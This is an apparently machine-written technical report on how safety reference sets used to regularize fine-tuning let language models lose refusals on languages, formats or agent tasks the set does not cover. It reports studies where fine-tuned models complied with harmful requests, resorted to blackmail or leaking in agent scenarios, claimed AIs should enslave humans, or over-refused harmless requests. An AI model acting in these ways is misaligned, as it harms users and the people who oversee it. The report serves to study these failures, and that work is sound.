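# How narrow reference sets for safety regularization let models regress outside their coverage

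## What a safety reference set is and how it is used in fine-tuning

A safety reference set is a fixed collection of prompts, often with a response attached to each, that a developer uses during fine-tuning to preserve a language model's safe behaviour. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller, specialised set of examples to improve it at a particular task, such as answering medical questions or following a company's programming conventions. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so it can also change the model's behaviour on other subjects, including its refusals of harmful requests. Using a reference set limits this side effect on the prompts in the set. Those prompts are only a small sample of what users will type, and behaviour on the rest may get worse while every measurement on the set looks good.

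### What safety training gives a model and how fine-tuning erodes it

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text. Nothing in this training teaches it to treat a request for a recipe differently from a request for a bomb design. Developers then train it further on examples of good responses and on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended result as a model that complies with ordinary safe prompts and refuses harmful ones. Tests measure this with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. In this report, "starting model" means the safety-trained model before any new fine-tuning, and "task data"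 means the examples used to fine-tune it for a new purpose.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass over Alpaca, a general-purpose collection of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the share of responses with the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Across all the harmless datasets tried, both models were consistently less safe on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on the other categories.

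Alssum and colleagues treat this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the older task. Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to lose an old skill when training on a new one changes the weights that the old skill depended on.

Newer models show the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) updated all the weights of two chat models on just 100 Alpaca examples. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell much less, from 68.6% to 55.0% for Llama and from 74.3% to 69.7% for Qwen. Training on ten safety examples afterwards returned attack success to zero, which suggests that the model still recognised harmful requests but had stopped acting on that recognition. With LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small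 set of added weights, attack success on the Llama model was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. These tests were mainly in English.

How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the training settings. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate (the size of each weight change) and smaller batches than the official Llama-2 recipe that Qi and colleagues followed. Qi and colleagues had already found that such settings generally do more damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate, batch size and similar settings without adding any safety data. This cut attack success on Llama-2-7b-Chat from about 16% to under 5% after training on Dolly, another harmless dataset. After training on a third dataset, ORCA, attack success was 0.2% or lower. Safety erosion from harmless data is therefore common but not inevitable.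 *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports that it can compound when a model is fine-tuned several times in a row.

### How the set enters training

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. In the usual arrangement the reference set adds a second term to it:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta)$$

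Here θ is the model's current weights, L_task is the loss on the task data, and D_i is a penalty that grows as behaviour on the i-th of the n reference prompts moves away from its target. The weight λ sets how much the penalties count relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large λ freezes behaviour on the reference set, but the model learns the task less well. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with λ = 50 and only eight reference prompts in its main experiments.

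The penalty is summed only over the reference prompts. It can influence behaviour on kinds of input that the set lacks only indirectly, through shared weights. A large network has many ways to keep the penalty low on a finite set of prompts while its behaviour changes on other inputs.

Methods differ in what D_i holds in place. One option is the model's outputs, meaning the whole distribution of probabilities over what it might say. The standard measure of change here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting distribution P and a new distribution Q it is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P × ln(P/Q), and its unit is the nat. Suppose that the only possible responses to some harmful request are to refuse or to comply. The starting model refuses 99% of the time and the fine-tuned model 90% of the time. Then

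$$\text{KL} = 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.90} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.10} \approx 0.094 - 0.023 = 0.071 \text{ nats}$$

The divergence between identical distributions is zero. If refusals fell to 50%, it would be 0.64 nats, and at 10% it would be 2.22. The order of the models also matters, since swapping P and Q would change the first figure from 0.071 to 0.14. Even though harmful compliance has increased tenfold, the divergence of 0.071 is small.

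In a real model, the outcomes are the tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position in the response. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this KL penalty with the starting model as the first argument. It argues that training on refusal text raises the probability of one set of words, while KL also preserves the other information in the starting model's probabilities. Logit distillation is similar but matches the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

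A developer can instead pair each harmful prompt in the reference set with a written refusal and mix these pairs into the task data, a practice known as replay. The penalty is −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the stored refusal. Training therefore pushes the model toward the developer's wording, which may be more cautious than anything the starting model would have produced. Qi and colleagues tried replay on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca. The harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% without these examples to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, but remained far above the starting model's 5.5%.

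The remaining option is to keep the model's hidden states, the long vectors of numbers it computes between prompt and output, close to their original values. Lu and colleagues record the final hidden state for each reference prompt before fine-tuning, then penalise the squared distance between that recorded state and the current one. Anchoring is the general term for penalising or blocking change from the starting model, whether in its outputs, hidden states or weights.

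Whatever D_i measures, the loss contains only its average, which can be acceptable even when some individual values are not. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) defines the degradation on a safety example as the drop in the log-probability of the safe response, relative to the starting model, and proves that the mean can be low even when a fixed fraction of examples degrades severely. For example, if 5% of the set degrades by 2 nats each, which makes the safe response about seven times less likely, and the rest does not change, the mean is only 0.1. The paper's remedy is to cap the fraction of examples that degrade beyond a threshold, but the cap, like the average, constrains only examples in the set.

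### Coverage and off-coverage regression

A hypothetical company has a reference set of 500 harmful English chat requests, each paired with a polite refusal. It fine-tunes a safety-trained model using this set for regularization and finds that attack success on new English chat requests has not changed. Some months later, it offers the model to customers who write in Hindi and Portuguese. It also uses the model to build a software agent that reads files, runs commands and sends email for users.

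A reference set's coverage is the extent to which it includes the kinds of input people will give the model. These kinds are strata, which a developer may define by language, format, category of harm or a combination of these. The set in the example covers English chat but not Hindi chat, Portuguese chat or agent work. An off-coverage regression is behaviour that is worse than the starting model's on a kind of input the set lacks.

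That definition requires a comparison with the starting model. If the starting model already carried out a fifth of harmful requests in Hindi, and the fine-tuned model does the same, the company has inherited a safety problem, and better anchoring to the starting model would preserve it.

Agents are perhaps the harder case, because they do harm by running commands or sending messages rather than by writing forbidden text, and a stored refusal resembles neither. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on agent data that looks harmless can introduce misaligned behaviour across several models and domains. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where it could leak information or resort to blackmail. Fine-tuning on benign tool-use records raised the rate of such behaviour to 15.5%, and fine-tuning on ToolACE, a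 tool-use dataset, raised it to 7.3%, both clearly above the unmodified model's rate. Both increases followed ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it remains unclear how much a set of chat refusals would have reduced them.

### Three ways a reference set can fail

Suppose the company tests its model outside English chat and gets a poor safety score. To find out why, it needs to compare the model with one fine-tuned on the same task data without a reference set. The figures below are invented to show the possible patterns.

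| Failure | What the test counts | Starting model | Fine-tuned without the set | Fine-tuned with the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Harmful Hindi requests carried out | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Displacement | Harmful Hindi requests carried out | 5% | 30% | 45% |
| Overreach | Harmless requests refused | 4% | 4% | 40% |

In a gap, the reference set fails to protect a stratum that would also have regressed without the set. Here the task data caused the regression in Hindi, and the English refusals did not affect it. If the last figure had been 12%, the English refusals would have given Hindi some protection without any Hindi examples, which is called spillover. Gaps can persist even when a developer has some suitable data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues benchmarked seven ways of using a limited amount of alignment data and found that simply mixing it into training did not prevent misalignment,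 while a KL penalty on the same data did better.

Displacement is worse because the reference set leaves the company with weaker refusals in Hindi than it would have had without one. Without a reference set, training might weaken refusals moderately in every language. A penalty on changes in English rules out that solution, so training may settle on another that fits the task equally well and preserves English refusals but weakens Hindi refusals further.

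There is little direct evidence of displacement, in which a constraint makes a model behave worse on uncovered inputs than it would have without the constraint. The closest evidence comes from a stress test in which Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far its weights could move from the starting model. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%. Harm can therefore grow a lot even when the constrained quantity barely changes. But the training data were harmful by design, the constraint was on weights rather than on a set of prompts, and the test did not measure displacement. Displacement should count as a real possibility, but nobody has established how often it happens.

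Overreach is the opposite error, and a well-documented one, in which the model applies the set's lesson too broadly. A model trained on hundreds of refusals may begin to refuse anything that looks similar, and the company's agent may decline to "kill" a frozen program. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three tasks in turn with replay of stored responses. Attack success ended 51.1 percentage points below the starting model on average, but refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous ended 53.4 points above it, which a developer tracking only attack success would have missed. Refusals rose even though 150 of the 500 stored examples were harmless prompts with helpful answers.

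The distinction between a gap and overreach matters in practice because the natural response to a gap, adding more refusals in more languages, could plausibly make overreach worse.

### Emergent misalignment

The regressions described so far concern whether a model refuses the right requests. Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that no one requested. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning was about 50%. Broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a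 narrow kind of bad example is called emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add that both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the domain of the fine-tuning, and that the change must be more than a loss of capability, so they test the model before and after on identical prompts. Betley and colleagues also report that models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. That finding is awkward for a reference set made of refusals, such as the company's, whose 500 examples contain only explicitly harmful requests.

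## Why a constraint on a finite set leaves other behaviour free

A model with only two weights can match its reference set perfectly and get worse elsewhere as a result. Much of the arithmetic carries over to KL penalties on real language models, although those models have far more degrees of freedom and their responses to different prompts have more in common.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model takes a pair of numbers as input and outputs w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with starting weights (1, 1). The task data consist of one input, (1, 1), and training must move its output from 2 to 0. The reference set consists of one input, (1, 0), whose output is initially 1. The input (0, 1) represents everything the reference set leaves out, and its output is also initially 1.

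Without a reference set, fine-tuning only requires the two weights to add up to zero, and many pairs do. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reaches the pair nearest the starting weights, because each step moves the weights along the task input (1, 1). It stops at (0, 0), where the uncovered output has fallen from 1 to 0.

Now suppose the reference output has to stay at 1. This fixes w₁ at 1 and displaces the whole change onto w₂, so the only solution is (1, −1). The uncovered output falls to −1, twice as far as it falls without anchoring. If a positive output means refusing and a negative one means complying, the unanchored model's output of 0 on the uncovered input means neither, while the anchored model complies.

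| Input | Starting weights (1, 1) | No anchoring (0, 0) | Reference output fixed (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncovered (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Replacing the hard requirement with a penalty does not help. The loss (w₁ + w₂)² + λ(w₁ − 1)² reaches zero only at (1, −1) for any positive λ, so training that runs to convergence ends there, and λ affects only the path and speed.

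If the reference outputs are held fixed, adding a second reference input that is not a multiple of (1, 0) prevents any progress on the task. The two reference outputs determine both weights, so the model stays at (1, 1) and the task output stays at 2. Penalizing changes to the reference outputs instead allows partial progress. If the second reference input is (0, 1) and λ = 2, both weights settle at 0.5 and the task output settles at 1, halfway to its target.

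For an uncovered input (a, b), the unanchored update changes the output by −(a + b) and the anchored one by −2b. When a and b are positive, the reference set therefore reduces the change if a is larger than b and increases it if b is larger. The input (1, 0.1), which closely resembles the reference input, benefits from spillover: its output starts at 1.1 and drops to 0 without anchoring but only to 0.9 with it. If the reference input is (1, −1) instead, there is a gap. The reference output is 0 before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so the constraint has no effect, and a developer who monitors only that output would see no change. The output for (0, 1) falls to 0 with or without the constraint.

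*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves more general results for linear models that train on stored examples of an old task while learning a new one. In its core case, the old task contains inputs x₁ and x₂, and the new task contains x₃. The input x₂ overlaps with both x₁ and x₃, which do not overlap with each other. Without replay, learning x₃ causes an error on x₂ but not on x₁. Replaying x₂ removes that error but causes one on x₁. If x₁ occurs in nearly all the earlier tasks, replay turns negligible forgetting into severe forgetting.

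Choosing examples at random does not always prevent this. The paper constructs pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. It also shows that when two tasks' sets of solutions are at least 45 degrees apart, replay does not increase forgetting, averaged over the possible correct weights.

The effect also appears in small neural networks. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s. Replaying two images from the first task increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. When the network learned 0 versus 1 and then 6 versus 7, replay helped consistently. These experiments used very few stored examples, so they show that displacement can happen in a network but not how common it is in language models.

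### From two weights to billions

The example applies to a large network as long as the weights change only a little. If u is the change in the weights, the output for prompt x changes by roughly g(x)·u, where the gradient g(x) lists the output's sensitivity to each weight. The gradient takes the place of the input in the two-weight model. Fixing the output on a reference prompt r requires g(r)·u to be zero, but g(x)·u may still be large for another prompt x.

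This linear approximation seems to describe fine-tuned language models fairly well. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the overlaps between gradients change during fine-tuning but keep a stable directional structure. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) points out that theorems about linear models also apply to deep networks where the approximation holds. It could fail if the learning rate is high or the training run is long.

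The least realistic feature of the two-weight model is how little capacity it has. Two reference inputs were enough to stop it from learning its task, whereas a language model usually has spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of capacity by fine-tuning small English-trained models on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text the models had generated. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight before fine-tuning improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. A model trained on 17,000 tokens per weight was close to its capacity, and it got worse in English whenever it improved in Spanish. Some developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheaper to run, so this conflict may be more common in those models.

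A model with spare capacity can learn the task and satisfy the reference set at the same time. In the two-weight model, the constraints left one solution, which happened to be bad. In a language model they leave a huge number of solutions, and the starting point, the task data and the training procedure determine which one training reaches. The two-weight model can't show whether that solution will be better or worse on uncovered inputs than the one reached without a reference set.

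### Changes that cost almost nothing

A KL penalty leaves some freedom even in directions it does constrain, and a short derivation shows how much. Let P₀ be the starting model's distribution over responses to one prompt, and P_u the distribution after the weights change by u. For a response y, let s(y) be the gradient of ln P₀(y) with respect to the weights and H(y) the matrix of its second derivatives. For small u,

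$$\ln P_u(y) \approx \ln P_0(y) + u^\top s(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top H(y)\,u$$

Averaging ln P₀(y) − ln P_u(y) over the starting model's responses gives the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_u) \approx -\,u^\top \mathbb{E}[s] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top \mathbb{E}[H]\,u$$

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Differentiating that sum once shows that the average of s is zero, and differentiating it again shows that the average of H is minus the average of ssᵀ. The linear term disappears. Averaging what remains over the reference prompts gives

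$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ref}}\big[\text{KL}\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top F u, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ref}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_0}\big[s(x,y)\,s(x,y)^\top\big]$$

The matrix F is the Fisher information. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expansion with the two models in the opposite order, which makes no difference for small changes.

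The quantity uᵀFu is the average of (u·s)², so it measures how strongly an update u changes the log-probabilities of responses to the reference prompts. F doesn't depend on any other prompts. As Latif and colleagues note, the weights can move a long way with little increase in KL in directions where a step of length 1 gives a small uᵀFu. Suppose the average KL must stay below 0.01 nats. If a step of length 1 in some direction gives uᵀFu = 1, the weights can move 0.14 units in that direction. If it gives 0.0001, they can move 14 units, provided the approximation still holds at that distance.

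The two-weight model fits this formula exactly if its output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. An update u then gives a KL divergence of ½(u·x)² on an input x. For the unanchored update, (−1, −1), the divergence is half a nat on both the reference input and the uncovered one. For the anchored update, (0, −2), it is zero on the reference input and 2 nats on the uncovered one.

### From divergence to a limit on harm

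Developers care about harmful responses more than about nats. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. For any event, such as a response that a judge would label harmful, the probabilities under two distributions differ by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. The same holds for averages over many prompts, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality). If the average KL on some distribution of prompts is κ, then

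$$|\text{new harmful rate} - \text{starting harmful rate}| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

An average KL of 0.01 nats therefore limits the change to √0.005, or about 7 percentage points, on that distribution. The limit is tighter for a model that starts out very safe. If the starting harmful rate is 1%, solving the KL formula directly for the two outcomes "harmful" and "not harmful" gives a new rate of at most about 3%.

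This κ applies to whole responses, but training software often reports KL per token. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the bound that multiplies the per-token average by the maximum response length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token response can accumulate 2 nats, which makes the Pinsker limit 100 points and therefore useless. Lowering the limit to 7 points would require an average of 0.00005 nats per token.

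The limit also applies only to the distribution as a whole. Suppose Hindi requests make up 1% of the reference prompts. If their average divergence is 1 nat and the divergence on all other prompts is zero, the overall average is still 0.01 nats. The limit for Hindi alone is then √0.5, or about 71 percentage points. The table gives the corresponding figures for other shares at the same overall average.

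| Stratum's share of the reference prompts | Highest possible average KL within it | Pinsker limit on the change in harmful rate | Highest possible harmful rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 nats | 7 points | 3% |
| 10% | 0.1 nats | 22 points | 13% |
| 1% | 1 nat | 71 points | 65% |
| 0.5% | 2 nats | 100 points | 87% |
| 0% | no limit | no limit | 100% |

For a stratum with a 1% share, the exact calculation allows almost as large a change as Pinsker's inequality does. A model that initially complied with 1% of harmful Hindi requests could come to comply with 65% while the monitored average stayed at 0.01.

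Training has no particular tendency to produce these worst cases, but the loss penalizes them only weakly. A divergence of 1 nat in a stratum with a 1% share adds only 0.01λ to the loss, so a modest improvement on the task data can outweigh it.

### When a limit carries over to other prompts

A developer who knows how the reference prompts differ from those of real users can sometimes transfer the limit. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x under the reference distribution and q(x) its probability in use. If q(x) is never more than M times p(x), the average KL in use is at most M times the average on the reference distribution, and

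$$|\text{change in harmful rate in use}| \le \sqrt{M\kappa/2}$$

Suppose that Hindi makes up 1% of the reference distribution and 30% of real use, and that the Hindi requests are of the same kind in both. Then M is 30, and an average KL of 0.01 nats on the reference distribution gives a limit of √0.15, or about 39 points, across all use. This limit is crude because it treats every request as if it were as under-represented as the Hindi ones, but it is guaranteed to hold. If the reference distribution contains no Hindi, no finite M exists and there is no guarantee.

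The condition applies to everything the model reads, including instructions the user never sees. Latif and colleagues placed a safety prompt before each request during training and removed it for testing. They point out that a KL penalty computed with the safety prompt does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes without the prompt, even if the users' requests are identical.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a related result for developers who lack the data originally used for safety training and substitute another safety dataset. Their safety gap is the amount by which the fine-tuned model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest achievable loss. For a model that minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on the substitute data, they show that

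$$\text{safety gap} = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O(\text{mismatch in prompts}) + O(\text{mismatch in responses})$$

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". The mismatch in prompts is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, meaning the largest difference in probability that they assign to any group of prompts. The mismatch in responses combines the same measure with a KL divergence. Raising λ shrinks only the 1/λ term. If the substitute data omit a stratum that made up 10% of the original prompts, the mismatch in prompts is at least 0.1 however strong the penalty is.

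The theorem gives an upper bound, so similar datasets guarantee a small gap, but dissimilar ones need not produce a large one. The proof also assumes that log-probabilities stay within a fixed range, which a severe safety regression can violate by making a safe response extremely unlikely.

A companion theorem bounds the loss of task performance by λ times a sum over prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data, with each prompt weighted by how much its responses in the two datasets differ. If no prompt occurs in both, the bound is zero. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to give the task's responses on task prompts and the safety set's responses on safety prompts, with no interference between them. In the two-weight model, by contrast, everything interferes. A perfectly flexible model would have no trouble learning its task, but the theorem doesn't restrict its responses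 to prompts that are in neither dataset.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a limit on how far the weights may move, which needs no safety data. Under this limit, the safety gap can grow by at most the permitted distance times a constant that reflects how steeply the safety loss changes near the starting weights. In their experiments, the limit kept the gap small but hindered task learning more than the data penalty did.

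Their experiments offer only indirect evidence on coverage. They first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset that stood in for the original safety data, then fine-tuned it with either Alpaca or Alpaca-GPT-4 as the substitute. The loss on Orca stayed lower with Alpaca-GPT-4, whose responses, like Orca's, come from GPT-4. But Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4 have identical prompts, so the comparison tests response similarity and leaves the prompt term untested.

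*RECALL* (2026) comes closer to testing coverage, in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. During fine-tuning, one group of models replayed stored data from a whole family of tasks, while another replayed only the part relevant to the tasks being improved. Success on the remaining tasks was 90.0% with the broader data and 83.6% with the narrower, a statistically significant difference. Penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks did not reliably make up for the missing data. The comparison concerns skills rather than refusals, but it shows that narrower coverage can reduce a large neural network's performance outside the stored examples.

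### Why protection often spreads anyway

Actual behaviour may be much better than the worst case a guarantee allows. Prompts that look different can depend on many of the same internal features, and an update that preserves the response to one then tends to preserve the responses to others.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, uses a formula for this. When a model takes a small training step on prompt x, the change in its output on another prompt x′ depends on the overlap between the two prompts' gradients. If Hindi and English requests for the same dangerous information have similar gradients, a correction that restores refusal in English will also help in Hindi, just as the input (1, 0.1) benefited in the two-weight model. If the gradients barely overlap, the correction has almost no effect in Hindi.

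Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, which normally made it worse at questions on science and general knowledge. A KL penalty almost eliminated this loss, and it worked equally well whether the reference text came from the model itself or from the training data of a different model. The model's own samples were ordinary documents, such as a medical trial report and an essay on Cinderella, while the tests consisted of questions, so the penalty evidently protected performance on a format unlike that of the reference text. This is encouraging, but the reference text was a broad sample of everything the model had learned to write, whereas a few hundred English refusals cover only a narrow part of it.

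Shared features can spread damage as well as protection, which may be how training on insecure code leads to emergent misalignment. A reference set limits such damage only if its examples also depend on the features that change.

### Divergence on the task data

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that a model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. If so, a developer could limit forgetting everywhere by monitoring that divergence on the task data, without having to guess which other prompts to cover.

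One study compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example responses, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful responses. It trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. At the same level of performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. It also produced a smaller KL divergence from the original model, and a curve based on KL divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across runs.

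In a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, the figure was 96%. The task had many solutions, because any even digit counted as correct for an even image. From these, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed training labels that solved the task with the least possible KL divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which supports the idea that the divergence matters more than the training method.

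Other predictors did worse on the digit task. Changes in hidden activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation, and a measure of weight change that used the Fisher information on the old task's inputs explained 58%. The Fisher measure is closely related to ½uᵀFu, so its result suggests that the expansion may predict forgetting poorly once fine-tuning has moved the weights far.

Later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL on the training data and forgetting for one dataset, but often a negative one for another. Each correlation is based on only six runs. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL tracked forgetting in models trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those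 that score well. It found no such association for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

Luo and colleagues dispute the principle more directly. They argue that forgetting depends on drift on the old tasks' inputs, and that KL on the new task can serve as a proxy for that drift only if the new inputs are similar enough to the old ones. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence with GRPO. On a 4-billion-parameter model, a KL penalty on the current task raised final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but the benefit was not consistent across three model sizes. Their own method, which protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, reached 67.3% on the same model. It also kept KL on the earlier tasks much lower than GSPO, another reinforcement learning method, did.

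The two-weight model helps to reconcile these findings. Its anchored and unanchored solutions give the same output on the task input, so divergence on the task data can't distinguish them, yet one changes the uncovered output twice as much as the other. The experiments in *RL's Razor* mostly compare models that solve a task with different responses, and there a smaller divergence may well indicate a gentler update. But a reference set can also affect which weight setting training reaches among the many that produce the same task responses, and that choice can't be determined from the task data.

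Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why larger shifts on a new task disrupt older abilities. They measured forgetting with capability benchmarks, not refusals of harmful requests. The difference matters because refusals can erode far more than general knowledge, as they did in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

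## Penalties on the model's outputs

Two developers can both fine-tune with "a KL penalty against the starting model" at the same weight λ and still preserve different behaviour, because the phrase doesn't specify which prompts the penalty uses, where the responses come from, which model comes first in the formula, or which tokens it includes.

### What a KL penalty compares

To compute the penalty, the training software feeds a prompt and a response to both the starting model and the current one. At each position in the response, both models use the prompt and the earlier tokens to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty at that position is the divergence between the two distributions, and the penalty for the response is the average over all positions.

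The source of the responses matters because the software compares the models only after openings that appear in those responses. If every response in a reference set is a refusal, the penalty does not measure what the model would write after "Sure, here is". Responses sampled from the model during training include such openings only once the model has begun to produce them.

The order of the two models in the divergence determines which kind of change it penalizes more. Suppose the starting model carries out some harmful request once in 10,000 attempts and the fine-tuned model does so once in ten. The divergence is 0.10 nats with the starting model first and 0.60 with the fine-tuned model first. If the starting rate were one in a million, the 0.10 would hardly change, but the 0.60 would rise to 1.06. The penalty falls mainly on the loss of things the starting model often did when that model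 comes first, and on new behaviour it almost never showed when the fine-tuned model comes first. Safety teams often worry most about such new behaviour.

The choice of prompts has the most direct effect on coverage.

| Where the developer computes the penalty | Usual source of responses | Behaviour it constrains directly |
|---|---|---|
| Task data | Written answers in the task data | The new task, including whatever the developer wants to change |
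| Separate safety data | Stored answers or the starting model's samples | The kinds of request in the reference set |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | Samples from the model in training | The training prompts, together with any safety prompt attached to them |

Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty to about 300 separate alignment examples. A penalty on the task data needs no safety examples, but it can protect other behaviour only through shared weights.

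### A penalty on the task data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested how far that indirect protection extends. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four narrow datasets that pair innocent-looking requests with subtly harmful answers. One contains programming tasks answered with insecure code, and the others contain bad legal, medical and security advice. The KL penalty used the same 5,400 training examples as the task loss, with λ = 0.1, so none of its prompts came from outside the narrow domain.

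The study measured general misalignment with 24 open-ended prompts (eight questions in three formats each). It measured in-domain misalignment with 30 held-out questions from each dataset. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. A high in-domain rate is a good result for a method, because it shows that the model still learned from the task data.

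Two of the alternatives are useful comparisons. Feature-distance regularization (LDIFS) penalizes the squared distance between the two models' hidden states on the task data. Interleaving adds harmless requests with helpful answers to the task data, equal in number to 5% of it. Each cell below gives general and then in-domain misalignment, in percent. The study reports no LDIFS result for the 32B model.

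| Model and dataset | No safeguard | KL | LDIFS | Interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.6 / 53.0 | 0.6 / 51.7 |
| 7B, legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 21.2 |
| 7B, medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 4.4 / 52.0 |
| 7B, security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 24.4 / 17.7 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| 32B, code | 4.2 / 56.7 | 0.0 / 23.2 | – | 0.8 / 55.9 |
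| 32B, legal | 40.8 / 31.3 | 5.8 / 7.7 | – | 3.2 / 28.4 |
| 32B, medical | 35.4 / 64.3 | 2.5 / 37.7 | – | 11.3 / 59.1 |
| 32B, security | 40.8 / 25.3 | 2.9 / 6.3 | – | 5.3 / 21.3 |

The KL penalty removed most of the general misalignment, even though it was computed without any general questions. Averaged over the four datasets, it cut the 7B model's rate of misaligned answers by 92% on general questions and by 46% on in-domain questions. But before fine-tuning, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to general questions only 0.08% of the time. All four of its KL-trained versions still exceeded that rate, so each had regressed outside the penalty's coverage.

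The penalty also restrains learning of the task along with the harmful lesson, since both change the model's outputs on the same prompts. The trade-off is clearest on the medical data, where Kaczér and colleagues varied λ for the 7B model.

| λ | General misalignment | In-domain misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
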